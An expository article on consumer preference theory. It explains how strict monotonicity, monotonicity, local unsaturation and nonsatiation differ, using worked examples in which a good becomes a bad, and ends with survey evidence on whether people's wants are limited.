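# Local unsaturation and strict monotonicity: preferences in which a good can become a bad

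## Bundles, goods, bads and having enough

Strict monotonicity and local unsaturation are assumptions that economists make about preferences, meaning how a person or other agent ranks the things it might have. Under strict monotonicity, more of any good is always an improvement. Local unsaturation, which most textbook authors call local nonsatiation, is weaker. It requires only that, whatever the agent has, some small change would be an improvement, and that change may be a reduction. Both are attempts to make precise the idea that "more is better", which is part of nearly every introductory model of consumer choice.

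Local unsaturation and strict monotonicity differ when a person can have too much of a good, such as sugar in coffee. For many drinkers the first spoon improves the cup, the second makes little difference and the fifth spoils it. Strict monotonicity rules out these preferences, but local unsaturation allows them as long as there is always some other small change that the drinker would welcome.

### Bundles and rankings

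An agent ranks bundles. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. *Microeconomics* (Pindyck and Rubinfeld, 2005) also calls a bundle a "market basket", and one of its examples contains 20 units of food and 30 of clothing. The coffee drinker's bundles have two entries, the spoons of sugar in her cup and the biscuits beside it, so (1, 2) means one spoon and two biscuits.

The consumption set is the set of all bundles over which an agent has preferences. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) take it to be all pairs of non-negative numbers, which allows half a spoon of sugar but not minus one biscuit. They concede that a ninth of a car has little meaning, but treat quantities as continuous because this makes trade-offs easier to describe. They use the word "good" broadly, for any item that a bundle can contain. A good can be a potato, an hour of leisure,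 or a consideration that the agent has in mind, such as the attention she gives to each of two projects or her partner's welfare. Economists also use the word more narrowly, for an item the agent wants more of, and a good can become a bad only in this sense.

A preference relation is the agent's ranking of bundles, two at a time. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, starts from the comparison "at least as good as" and derives strict preference and indifference from it. The agent strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. She is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other.

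Economists usually require the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if the agent can compare any two bundles. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Neither is guaranteed to hold. *Preference and Indifference Curves*, an open textbook chapter from Oregon State University, illustrates incompleteness with a diner who can't read Hindi and is given a menu written entirely in it.

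Transitivity is particularly problematic for indifference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, noted that the standard theory needs indifference to be transitive, which presupposes a power of discrimination that people do not have. In his example, someone prefers a cup of coffee with one cube of sugar to a cup with five. She is given 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first. Most economists set this difficulty aside, but it bears on local unsaturation, which concerns changes far too small for anyone to taste.

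A utility function gives each bundle a number, with a higher number for a bundle that the agent prefers. Suppose that the coffee drinker's utility is the number of biscuits plus a value for the sugar:

u(s, b) = h(s) + b

Here s is the number of spoons and b is the number of biscuits. The table below gives the values of h(s), which is linear between them. The last column gives the number of biscuits that brings her total to 4.

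| Spoons of sugar (s) | Value of the sugar, h(s) | Effect of the last spoon | Biscuits needed for a utility of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | improvement | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | none | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | worse | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | worse | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | worse | 6 |

Utility numbers represent only the order in which a consumer ranks bundles. Pindyck and Rubinfeld illustrate this with a utility function equal to food times clothing. Multiplying it by four changes the levels 25, 50 and 100 to 100, 200 and 400 but leaves the consumer's ranking of baskets unchanged. In the coffee example, the first spoon really does compensate the drinker for the loss of two biscuits, because this follows from how she ranks bundles. But although the bundle (1, 2) has a utility of 4 and the bundle (1, 0) has a utility of 2, this does not mean that the first is twice as good for her. Magnitudes have meaning only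 when there is risk. If the agent chooses among gambles by their expected utility, the curvature of the function expresses her attitude to risk.

### Indifference curves

An indifference curve consists of all the bundles that an agent ranks equally. It is like a contour line on a map, with utility in place of altitude. The first and last columns of the table give points on one such curve for the coffee drinker. The curve falls from (0, 4) to (1, 2), stays flat to (2, 2), then rises through (3, 3) and (4, 4) to (5, 6).

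Textbook indifference curves slope downward, which Pindyck and Rubinfeld derive from the assumption that more is better. If a curve sloped upward, the consumer would be indifferent between two baskets even though one held more of everything. The coffee drinker is indifferent in this way between (1, 2) and (4, 4), because the two extra biscuits only make up for the three extra spoons of sugar, one of which does nothing for her and two of which she would rather not have.

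The slope of the curve shows how she values additional sugar at each quantity. Up to one spoon, sugar is a good. Between one and two spoons it is a neutral good, meaning that the quantity makes no difference to her. Beyond two it is a bad, meaning that she prefers less of it at that bundle. The definition has to specify the bundle because the sugar is the same throughout and only her bundle has changed.

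### Three kinds of "not wanting more"

Some things are unwanted in any quantity. Pindyck and Rubinfeld give the examples of air pollution and asbestos in housing insulation. They count clean air instead of pollution, and asbestos removal instead of asbestos. This turns each bad into a good, so the rest of the theory applies unchanged. The same method would work for salt in coffee.

Relabelling cannot make sugar a good at every quantity. If a cup starts with five spoons of sugar and one counts the spoons left out, leaving out each of the first three improves the cup, leaving out the fourth makes no difference, and leaving out the fifth makes it worse. Whichever way one counts, the quantity is a good over one range and a bad over another. Relabelling therefore removes only those bads that are bad at every quantity.

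Having too much of one thing is also different from having enough of everything. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer with an ideal bundle in mind, who prefers any bundle that is closer to it. One of their measures of distance is the sum of the shortfalls and excesses. If a second coffee drinker's ideal is two spoons and three biscuits, then her utility is

u(s, b) = −(|s − 2| + |b − 3|)

Her utility is zero at her ideal bundle, (2, 3), and negative everywhere else. A third spoon lowers her utility by one unit, and so does a fourth biscuit.

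Such a bundle is called a satiation point, or bliss point. Border defines a satiation point as a bundle at least as good as every other in the consumption set, which allows ties. W. W. Norton's *Preferences* (2010), a set of teaching slides, defines it as a bundle that the consumer strictly prefers to any other. Someone who wanted exactly three biscuits and was equally happy with one spoon or two would have several satiation points under Border's definition and none under the stricter one. Border's definition is more useful here because it includes every bundle from which the agent cannot improve her position, even when several tie for best.

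"Satiation point" also has a looser usage, which causes more confusion. A textbook from Macmillan applies the term to a single good, at the quantity where more of it stops being better. The first jelly bean may please, but the 1,437th might make the eater ill. Someone can be satiated with one good in this sense and still have no satiation point as Border defines it. The drinker in the table is satiated with sugar after one spoon, but another biscuit would improve any bundle she could hold.

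### Budgets and free disposal

The bundle an agent ends up with depends on both her ranking of bundles and her budget, which is the wealth she can spend at given prices. A bundle is affordable if its total cost does not exceed that wealth. In this simple model, the budget also measures her general-purpose resources, since she can spend it on any mixture of goods that the prices allow.

Suppose a spoon of sugar costs one coin and a biscuit costs two. With five coins, the drinker in the table does best to buy one spoon and two biscuits, and has nothing left over. With nine coins, she still buys one spoon but now buys four biscuits. The drinker with an ideal bundle wants two spoons and three biscuits, which cost eight coins, so if she has twenty she leaves twelve unspent.

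Economists adopted the weaker assumption largely to exclude that second pattern. Jehle (2002) explained its purpose in *Question about local non satiation*, a reply on a course discussion board. Together with continuity (roughly, the requirement that very small changes in bundles do not abruptly reverse a strict preference), it is meant to be just strong enough to ensure that a consumer spends her whole budget. His example of an agent that the assumption excludes has the utility function −(x + y), so she dislikes both goods. She can do better by having a little less at every bundle except the empty one, which is her satiation point because the consumption set contains no negative quantities.

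The claim that more is better often comes with the idea of free disposal, the ability to discard any quantity of a good at no cost. Sugar in packets on the saucer comes with free disposal because the drinker can leave the packets there, but sugar already stirred into the cup does not. According to the chapter from Oregon State University, with free disposal it seems reasonable to assume that more is better, and certain that more is at least not worse. Only the second claim follows from free disposal. For a drinker who wants only one packet, five free packets are no worse than one because the other four can be ignored, but they are also no better, and strict monotonicity requires them to be better.

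### Why models assume that more is better

Economists usually assume that more is better for practical reasons. Pindyck and Rubinfeld believe their basic assumptions hold for most people in most situations, but they say they adopt this one "for pedagogic reasons", because it simplifies the graphs. They leave bads out of the early analysis because most consumers would not choose to buy them. That defence is fair when people buy goods separately and choose how much of each to buy, but weaker when goods come together in set quantities, as when a café serves its coffee already sweetened.

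The Oregon State chapter goes further, claiming that its most important results hold with completeness and transitivity alone, and that life is merely "much easier" if more is also better. This is right about some results. Both textbooks use "more is better" to prove the standard lesson that indifference curves do not cross. If two curves met at A, they argue, the consumer would be indifferent between A and some bundle B on one curve, and between A and some bundle D on the other. She would then be indifferent between B and D, although B can be chosen to hold more of both goods. But Border obtains the essential point from the ranking alone. Given transitivity, any two sets of mutually indifferent bundles are either identical or have no bundle in common.

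Other results do need a further assumption. The drinker with an ideal bundle has complete and transitive preferences, yet she leaves twelve coins unspent. A theory in which consumers spend all they have must rule out preferences like hers, and the assumption that "more is better" does this.

The course slide *Well-Behaved Preferences* uses "monotonicity" for the assumption that more of any commodity is always an improvement, and explains it as "no satiation and every commodity is a good". Those are two separate claims. The drinker in the table satisfies only the first, because she can always do better but sugar is not always a good to her. Local unsaturation rules out satiation without requiring every commodity to be a good.

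How much of what economists prove by assuming that "more is better" can they still prove without the part of that assumption she violates? And if an agent can have too much of some things, does it ever stop acquiring the means to get others?

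## Strict monotonicity, monotonicity and local unsaturation defined

The coffee drinker can always do better, but not always by having more. Economists identify which version of "more is better" she violates using several conditions, which differ in which changes must count as improvements.

For two bundles x and y, x ≥ y means that x has at least as much of every good as y, and x ≫ y means that x has strictly more of every good. So (2, 3) ≫ (1, 2), but (2, 2) is only ≥ (1, 2), because both bundles have the same number of biscuits. The symbol ≻ stands for strict preference, X for the consumption set, and d(x, y) for the straight-line distance between two bundles. For example, the distance from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4) is 0.5.

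| Condition | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | If x ≥ y and x ≠ y, then x ≻ y | More of at least one good, and less of none, is an improvement |
| Monotonicity | If x ≫ y, then x ≻ y | More of every good at once is an improvement |
| Local unsaturation | For every x in X and every ε > 0, there is a y in X with d(x, y) < ε and y ≻ x | However small the permitted change, some change is an improvement |
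| Nonsatiation | For every x in X, there is a y in X with y ≻ x | No bundle is a satiation point |

Authors use different names for these conditions. Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer Theory*, use "monotonic" for the strict condition in the first row. Oyama (2025), in *Classical Demand Theory*, uses the textbook term for local unsaturation and the table's names for the other conditions. Oyama also adds weak monotonicity, which requires x to be at least as good as y whenever x ≥ y, so more is never worse but need not be better.

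Preferences are locally unsaturated if, for every bundle and every distance, however small, the agent prefers some other bundle within that distance. The preferred bundle can contain more or less of a good. If the drinker has four spoons and two biscuits and the distance is 0.01, she would be better off with either 0.005 of a biscuit more or 0.005 of a spoon less. The choice of units doesn't matter, because switching from spoons to grams changes the distances, but the condition must hold at every distance.

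Barten and Böhm define the condition separately for each bundle. A consumer is locally not satiated at x if every neighbourhood of x, however small, contains a bundle she prefers to x. This is useful because preferences can meet the condition almost everywhere and fail it at a single bundle. The second coffee drinker can improve on any bundle except her ideal, (2, 3), by moving slightly towards it.

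### From the strongest condition to the weakest

If the consumption set is the non-negative orthant (all bundles with no negative quantity), each condition in the table implies the one below it.

Strict monotonicity implies monotonicity because a bundle with more of every good also has more of at least one good and less of none. Local unsaturation implies nonsatiation because it requires a better bundle near every bundle, while nonsatiation requires only that a better bundle exist somewhere.

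The step from monotonicity to local unsaturation takes slightly more work. Border proves it by adding a little of everything. Take any bundle x and any distance ε, and let n be the number of goods. Add the same small quantity λ of each good to x. The new bundle has more of every good, so by monotonicity the agent prefers it. It also belongs to the consumption set, because adding to a bundle cannot make any quantity negative. Its distance from x is

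√(λ² + λ² + … + λ²) = λ√n

which is less than ε as long as λ is less than ε/√n. With two goods and a permitted distance of 0.1, any λ below about 0.07 will do, so the agent could add 0.05 of a spoon and 0.05 of a biscuit.

The proof works only if the consumption set X contains the larger bundle. Oyama guarantees this by assuming that whenever X contains a bundle, it also contains every larger one.

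### Why the implications do not reverse

Monotone preferences need not be strictly monotone. Suppose an agent cares only about complete pairs of shoes, so her utility from x left shoes and y right shoes is min(x, y), the smaller of the two numbers. Her preferences are monotone because more of both raises the smaller number. Strict monotonicity would also require her to prefer (3, 2) to (2, 2), but she is indifferent between them because the third left shoe has no partner.

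Monotonicity therefore allows neutral goods but, as Border shows, rules out bads if preferences are continuous. Suppose that x has at least as much of every good as y. Adding a small quantity of every good to x gives a bundle with more of everything than y, so the agent prefers it to y, however small the addition. As the addition shrinks to zero, this bundle approaches x, so by continuity x is at least as good as y.

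The first coffee drinker's preferences therefore violate both monotonicity and strict monotonicity. The bundle (4, 2.5) has more sugar and more biscuits than (1, 2), but its utility is 2.5, while that of (1, 2) is 4. Her preferences are still locally unsaturated, because a little more biscuit improves every bundle. Border gives another example of preferences that are locally unsaturated but not monotone, the utility function y − (x − 1)², in which the first good has an ideal quantity and more of the second is always better.

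One exercise in a set of advanced microeconomics notes, also titled *Classical Demand Theory*, is to prove that transitive preferences are monotone if they satisfy both local unsaturation and weak monotonicity. Suppose that x has more of every good than y. By local unsaturation, there is a bundle z that the agent prefers to y and that is so close to y that x still has more of every good than z. By weak monotonicity, x is at least as good as z. Since z is better than y, x is also better than y by transitivity.

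Together with Border's result, this means that for continuous preferences on the non-negative orthant, monotonicity is the same as local unsaturation plus the requirement that more is never worse. An agent with free disposal always meets that requirement.

The converse of the last implication fails when utility has a flat stretch. Suppose there is only one good, and utility is x up to one unit, stays at 1 between one unit and two, and is x − 1 after that. The agent has no satiation point, because whatever quantity she has, some larger quantity is better. But at 1.5 units, every quantity within 0.1 gives her a utility of exactly 1, so no change that small is an improvement. The converse also fails if utility rises to a peak, falls, and later rises above that peak, because the agent is locally satiated at the peak although she would prefer a much larger quantity.

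### Thick indifference regions

With two goods, a flat stretch can become an area. Suppose the agent in the last example also has a second good that she doesn't care about. She is then indifferent among all bundles with between one and two units of the first good, and these bundles form a band rather than the thin curve of a textbook diagram.

Local unsaturation rules out such bands. Barten and Böhm say that no indifference class can have a "non-empty interior". With two goods, this means that no set of equally ranked bundles can contain a complete disc. If one did, any change smaller than the disc's radius would leave an agent at its centre equally well off.

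However, preferences without thick regions can still violate local unsaturation. The drinker with an ideal bundle has thin, diamond-shaped indifference curves around (2, 3), cut off where a quantity would become negative, but she is satiated at (2, 3).

People cannot perceive very small changes, so their preferences may have thick regions of indifference, which makes local unsaturation less realistic. If Luce's coffee taster cared only about sugar, a change of a hundredth of a cube would never be an improvement to her, and she would violate local unsaturation however much sugar her cup contained. But her indifference is not transitive, so she falls outside the standard theory anyway.

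Local unsaturation is an idealisation, but usually a harmless one. Suppose an agent can always find an improvement within some small distance, such as a tenth of a biscuit, but not within every distance, however small. When she spends as well as she can, the money she has left over cannot exceed the cost of a change of that size, because otherwise she could afford the improvement.

### What convexity adds

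Nonsatiation guarantees local unsaturation if the agent's preferences are also convex. In Border's definition, preferences are convex if, whenever y is better than x, every mixture of the two is also better than x. A mixture is a bundle (1 − t)x + ty with t between 0 and 1, so it lies on the straight line between x and y.

Arrow and Debreu (1954) rely on this combination in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, with prices at which no good is in excess demand. They assume that no consumer has a "point of saturation" and that preferences are convex in Border's sense, and from this they derive the local condition. If x is not a satiation point, some bundle z is better, although it may be far away. Convexity implies that a mixture a small fraction of the way from x to z is also better than x. The smaller the fraction,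 the closer the mixture is to x, so there is a better bundle within any distance of x.

The first coffee drinker's preferences are convex. She prefers (5, 10), with a utility of 8, to (1, 2), with a utility of 4, even though (5, 10) has far too much sugar for her taste. The bundle one hundredth of the way from (1, 2) to (5, 10) is (1.04, 2.08), which has a utility of 4.08.

Convex preferences can therefore violate local unsaturation only by having a satiation point. Convexity rules out both flat stretches and peaks with something better further away.

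But many authors use "convex" for a weaker property. Barten and Böhm, and Oyama, call preferences convex if any mixture of two bundles that are each at least as good as x is also at least as good as x. Border calls this weak convexity, and it isn't enough to derive local unsaturation. The utility function with a flat stretch between one unit and two satisfies it, because the quantities at least as good as 1.5 are all those from one unit upwards, with no gaps. Yet 1.65, which is a tenth of the way from 1.5 to the better quantity of 3, is no better than 1.5. Border also proves that, for continuous preferences on a convex consumption set, the two definitions coincide if local unsaturation holds. The difference matters only to someone deriving local unsaturation from convexity, as Arrow and Debreu did.

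### Why the consumption set matters

Border calls local unsaturation a joint condition on the preferences and the consumption set, since it depends on which bundles the set contains as well as on how the agent ranks them. Jehle's agent dislikes both goods. If the consumption set included negative quantities, she could always do better by having a little less, and the same utility function would satisfy local unsaturation.

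Arrow and Debreu's consumption set includes every bundle a person could conceivably choose if she had no budget constraint. It excludes impossible combinations, such as supplying more than 24 hours of labour in a day, and bundles too small to keep her alive.

When goods are indivisible, local unsaturation fails at every bundle. If sugar cubes and biscuits come only whole, the nearest alternative to any bundle is one unit away. The only bundle within a distance of one half is the one the agent already has, and she cannot prefer it to itself. This is true whatever her preferences, even if they are strictly monotone. Border's proof fails here because there is no bundle with 0.05 of a biscuit more.

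Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, show how this affects the interpretation of a purchase. In one example, two goods cost 4 and 3 per unit, and a consumer buys (1, 2) for 10 when she could have bought (2, 0) for 8. Prices then change to 5 and 2, and she buys (2, 0) for 10 when she could have bought (1, 2) for 9.

With divisible goods and local unsaturation, her choices would be contradictory. In the first case, (2, 0) would have left her two units of money to spare, so she could have afforded something slightly better than (2, 0). Her purchase would show that she strictly prefers (1, 2), and her second purchase would show the reverse. With whole units there is no contradiction, because she may be indifferent between the two bundles, and in neither case would the spare money have bought one more unit of either good. Her utility function can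 still be strictly increasing in both goods.

Most shoppers can spend their leftover money on something else. Polisson and Quah show that the usual interpretation is valid again if there is a further good that the consumer can buy in any quantity and always wants more of. One such good is enough for local unsaturation to hold over complete bundles, because adding a tiny amount of it always makes her better off, whatever else she has.

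Miralles and Pycia (2021), in *Foundations of pseudomarkets*, observe that money usually plays this role, and they study settings without it, such as the allocation of school places and the resettlement of refugees. In the mechanisms they analyse, participants spend tokens, which are worthless afterwards, on probabilities of receiving each object. A student's bundle is then a list of her chances of a place at each school. She can change these chances by as little as she likes, but once she is certain of a place at her favourite school, no change can make her better off, because no probability exceeds one.

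### Local unsaturation in a finite world

The student's case is an instance of a general result. Border proves that continuous preferences on any non-empty, closed and bounded set have a best bundle. A set is closed if it includes its own edges, and bounded if no quantity in it can grow without limit. No other bundle in the set, however close, is better than the best one, so local unsaturation fails at that bundle.

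Local unsaturation is a weaker assumption than strict monotonicity only if a larger bundle is always available. Suppose a bundle can contain at most five spoons of sugar and 100 biscuits, and an agent's utility is s + b for s spoons and b biscuits. She prefers any bundle with more of one good and no less of the other, so her preferences are strictly monotone. But she is satiated at (5, 100), where no larger bundle is available, so local unsaturation fails.

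Real resources are finite, so if the bundles that could actually exist form a closed set, local unsaturation is false over them for anyone with continuous preferences. The usual remedy is to extend preferences to bundles that nobody could produce. Arrow and Debreu note that they need to rule out saturation only at bundles "attainable with the present technological and resource limitations". For each of these, the consumption set must contain a better bundle, which need not be attainable. A person's attainable bundles are those she could have if she controlled the entire economy but still faced its resource limits, and Arrow and Debreu prove that this set is bounded.

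In a finite world, then, local unsaturation has to mean that for every bundle away from the physical limits, some small change is an improvement, and that at the limits only a shortage of supply can prevent such an improvement. It still follows that the agent's best attainable bundle must lie at some limit on supply. Otherwise, every sufficiently small change to it would be attainable, and one of those changes would be an improvement.

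She need not reach every limit. In the world with five spoons of sugar and 100 biscuits, the first coffee drinker would take all the biscuits but only one or two spoons of sugar. The drinker with an ideal bundle would take two spoons and three biscuits and leave the rest.

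## How a good becomes a bad while the agent never has enough

An agent can have too much of a good and still never be satisfied. The ideal quantity of that good may be fixed, or it may depend on what else the agent has. Two short utility functions illustrate these cases.

### Heat in a flat

A tenant likes to heat her flat, but only up to a point, and she always wants more of everything else that money can buy. Her utility is

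u(x, y) = y − (x − 1)²

where x is the quantity of heat and y is the quantity of everything else. This is Border's example of local unsaturation without monotonicity. The squared term is a penalty for missing her ideal quantity of heat, which is one unit.

If y stays fixed and x increases, her utility changes at a rate of 2(1 − x), the marginal utility of heat. This rate is positive below one unit, zero at one unit and negative above it, so heat is a good up to one unit and a bad beyond that. The marginal utility of everything else is always 1.

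Her indifference curves are y = c + (x − 1)², where c is the level of utility. Each curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at x = 1 and a slope of 2(x − 1). With no heat (x = 0), the slope is −2, so she would give up other things at a rate of two units per unit of heat to get a little heat. At x = 2 the slope is +2, so she would need to receive other things at the same rate to accept a little more heat.

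Her preferences are locally unsaturated because a small extra quantity t of other things always raises her utility by t. This holds even at the edges of the consumption set, where she has no heat or no other things. But her preferences are not monotone, because the bundle (3, 1) has more of both goods than (1, 0.5) but gives her a utility of −3 rather than 0.5.

Suppose heat and other things each cost one coin per unit, and she has ten coins. Each unit of heat she buys means buying one less unit of other things, so she buys heat until its marginal utility falls to 1, at x = 0.5. She spends the remaining 9.5 coins on other things. With a hundred coins, she still buys 0.5 units of heat, along with 99.5 units of other things, because the value of extra heat depends only on how much heat she already has.

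She stops short of her ideal quantity because heat costs money. If its price were 0.2 coins, she would buy 0.9 units, and Border notes that her demand never exceeds one unit. If she could get rid of surplus heat at no cost, say by opening a window, her utility would stay at y once x passed 1. This new utility function is the monotone hull of the original.

### Flour and water in a dough

A baker has to use all the flour and water she is given. She wants as much dough as possible, but too much of either ingredient spoils it. With x units of flour and y units of water, measured so that equal quantities are in balance, her utility is

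u(x, y) = x + y − (x − y)²

The marginal utility of flour is 1 − 2(x − y), and that of water is 1 + 2(x − y). Either good becomes a bad once its quantity exceeds the other's by more than half a unit.

| Flour, water | Utility | Marginal utility of flour | Marginal utility of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| (5.5, 5) | 10.25 | 0 | 2 |
| (6, 5) | 10 | −1 | 3 |
| (5, 6) | 10 | 3 | −1 |

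The two marginal utilities add up to 2 at every bundle, so flour and water can't both be bads at once. The slope of an indifference curve is minus the marginal utility of flour divided by that of water. It is −1 at (5, 5), zero at (5.5, 5) and one third at (6, 5). At (6, 5), the baker would need a third of a unit of water to offset each further unit of flour.

Adding the same quantity t to both ingredients leaves the difference between them unchanged and raises her utility by 2t. She can do this from any bundle, including one with no flour or no water, so her preferences are locally unsaturated. They are not monotone, because the bundle (3, 1) gives her a utility of 0 and the smaller bundle (1, 0.5) gives her 1.25.

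If each ingredient costs one coin per unit, the baker buys five units of each with ten coins and fifty of each with a hundred. Her demand for both keeps growing with her budget, unlike the tenant's demand for heat.

### A limit to each want, but none to all of them together

Given five units of water, the baker's ideal quantity of flour is 5.5 units. Given 5.5 units of flour, her ideal quantity of water is 6, which raises her ideal quantity of flour to 6.5, and so on without end. She would be satiated with both goods at once only if x = y + ½ and y = x + ½, and no bundle satisfies both equations. She can therefore be satiated with either good when the quantity of the other is fixed, and still never have enough overall.

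This depends on the two goods affecting each other. If the value of flour did not depend on the amount of water, and each had its own ideal quantity, the bundle containing both ideal quantities would be a satiation point. So with a fixed list of goods, an agent who can have too much of each avoids a satiation point only if the quantity at which some goods become bads depends on the quantities of the others.

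The half-unit margin in the baker's utility function is artificial because it is the same whatever the quantities. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, a study of how to share out wanted and unwanted items, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) give an example in which the turning point depends on the ratio of the two quantities. The utility of quantities a and b is the smallest of a + b, 4a − b and 4b − a. With one unit of b, utility rises until a reaches 1.5 and then falls, and with ten units of b it rises until a reaches 15. (They place the turning point at equal quantities, but under their formula it is at a = 1.5b.) Starting from one unit of each, the agent can keep doubling its utility without limit by doubling both quantities.

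The idea that each want has a limit is much older than these functions. In *Principles of Economics*, Marshall (1890) described human wants as countless but "generally limited and capable of being satisfied". His reason why people never have enough differs from the baker's, because he thought that new wants keep appearing, for better things and for different ones. In *Beyond Non-Satiation*, Pettini (2014) finds the same view among the early marginalists, the economists who first explained choice by the value of one more unit. They ranked needs in a hierarchy, in which satisfying one need gives rise to the next. In a model with a fixed list of goods, this explanation works only if the list is so long that nobody reaches the end of it.

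*Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) defines a condition, "upward local non-satiation", that helps show why local unsaturation permits such preferences. The condition requires that, for every bundle and every good, some arbitrarily small increase in that good alone is an improvement. The tenant's preferences violate it once she has one unit of heat, and the baker's violate it whenever one ingredient exceeds the other by half a unit or more.

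The paper presents this condition as weaker than full monotonicity, but for continuous utility it is equivalent to strict monotonicity. Suppose that one good increases from a lower to a higher quantity while the others stay fixed. Because utility is continuous, it must reach a maximum somewhere along the way. That maximum cannot come before the end, because a small further increase would raise utility. More of the good is therefore always better. Local unsaturation is weak because the agent can choose the direction of the change. Considering only small changes does not by itself weaken the condition.

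### When relabelling a bad works

Pindyck and Rubinfeld count clean air instead of pollution, which works because pollution is a bad in any quantity. If pollution can reach at most ten units, x units of pollution are 10 − x units of clean air. One more unit of clean air is one less unit of pollution, so the marginal utility of clean air has the same size as that of pollution and the opposite sign.

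The same step fails for the tenant's heat and for sugar in coffee, because whether more is better depends on how much there already is. For the baker, whether more flour is better depends on the amount of water. Leaving out some flour improves the dough when there is too much flour for the water and spoils it when there is too little, so neither "flour used" nor "flour left out" is always a good.

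A more drastic relabelling would replace heat with comfort, defined as −(x − 1)². This would simplify the tenant's preferences, making them strictly monotone, because she always wants more comfort and more of everything else. But it would complicate her budget, because comfort has no price of its own. Half a unit of heat and one and a half units give her the same comfort, but the second costs three times as much. Comfort also has a maximum, which she reaches at one unit of heat.

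Relabelling also fails if people disagree about whether something is a good or a bad. Bogomolnaia and colleagues mention teachers who enjoy classes that others hate. Counting classes avoided instead of classes taught turns a good into a bad for the teachers who enjoy them. Bogomolnaia and colleagues also describe hours of baby-sitting as "satiable", neither a good nor a bad, because someone may want a few hours but not many.

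Even if everyone agrees that the items are bads, relabelling them in terms of goods can change how a market works. *Competitive Allocation of a Mixed Manna* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two people, A and B, must share three chores. A would lose 10, 2 and 1 units of utility by doing the whole of each chore, and B would lose 1, 100 and 100. One can treat exemptions from the chores as goods and give each person one coin to buy them. At prices of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3 of a coin, A buys exemption from three quarters of the first chore, and B buys exemption from the remaining quarter and from all of the other two. Neither can do better at those prices, and nothing is left over.

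If the same prices are instead wages, and each person has to earn one coin by doing chores, the same division has A doing a quarter of the first chore and all of the other two, which lowers A's utility by 5.5. A would rather earn the whole coin by doing three units of the third chore, which would lower it by 3. Only one unit of that chore exists, so the market does not balance at these wages. This problem did not arise when A was buying exemptions, because nobody can hold a negative amount of an exemption. The market for chores balances at wages in the ratio 10 : 2 : 1, at which all three chores pay A the same per unit of utility lost. Relabelling chores as exemptions left each person's ranking of the possible divisions unchanged, but it limited what each could ask for.

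### What local unsaturation still rules out

Local unsaturation allows any number of goods to be bads, but they cannot all be bads everywhere. Li (2002) points out in *Local nonsatiation and bliss point* that if less of everything is always better, the agent's satiation point is the origin, the bundle with none of any good. The only possible changes from the origin are additions, so local unsaturation requires the agent to prefer at least some small addition to having nothing.

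Relabelling the bads by counting exemptions from them as goods does not solve this problem. The agent would always want more exemptions, but at the origin it already has all of them. The problem goes away if there is a single good that the agent always wants, as in the utility function y − x.

In an odd exception given by Jehle, the agent who dislikes both goods still has utility −(x + y), but its utility from having nothing is −1 instead of 0. The agent now prefers a tiny quantity of the goods to none, and at any other bundle it prefers a little less, so its preferences are locally unsaturated. They are not continuous, however, because utility approaches zero as the quantities shrink and then drops to −1 when both reach zero. Ruling out an agent who dislikes both goods therefore requires continuity as well as local unsaturation.

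Every item on a list can be a bad for someone, though it is hard to imagine a person for whom everything is a bad. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call an agent "repulsed" if no share of the items to be divided would be better for her than none. Anyone dividing household chores may be in that position, but if the list also includes free time or pay, she will probably want more of at least one item.

The other excluded case, joint satiation, is much more plausible for people. Some people may feel about everything money can buy the way the second coffee drinker feels about sugar and biscuits.

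### People who have enough

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people thought US$10 million or less would be enough. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, analysed sixteen years of survey data from 11,865 people in the United States. About a third reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer such wants on average.

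These answers make joint satiation with purchasable goods look fairly common, but they don't prove it. Someone who says $10 million would be enough may still prefer $11 million, and someone who can think of nothing she wants may still accept a slightly better mattress. The bundle may also contain things other than her own consumption. If she cares about her children or a charity, she can give the extra million to them.

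Economists have also resisted the result. CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* reports that their main objection was that insatiability is a founding principle of economics, so only very strong evidence could overturn it. The researchers say they asked editors and reviewers for evidence supporting the principle and received none. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the reply is reasonable if economists are claiming that everyone has unlimited wants. It matters less if they are only assuming this for convenience in a model.

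Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no sign of satiation when they compared rich and poor countries, or rich and poor people within a country. Reported well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount, even at high incomes. They conclude that if there is a satiation point, "we are yet to reach it". But they measured how well-being varies across groups, and average well-being can keep rising with income while a minority of people have all they want.

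Keynes, whom Pettini quotes, thought that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, those they feel whatever others have, and turn to "non-economic purposes". But he thought the desire to be superior to others might be insatiable, because it rises with the general level. Someone who has turned to non-economic purposes may still be locally unsaturated over everything she cares about, including her friendships and her garden. But if money cannot buy more of what she wants, she may leave some of her money unspent.

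Someone whose house is too full and who wants only more quiet satisfies local unsaturation, as long as she would welcome a little more quiet at every bundle she might have. Local unsaturation therefore does not require that people always be happier with more goods and more money, which is what Pettini takes non-satiation to mean. The potlatch, a ceremony of the Pacific Northwest in which hosts gave away or destroyed property, is a doubtful example of even a violation of monotonicity, though lecture notes from the University of Utah cite it as a historical one. The hosts gained standing by giving, so if standing counts as a good, they were exchanging one good for another.

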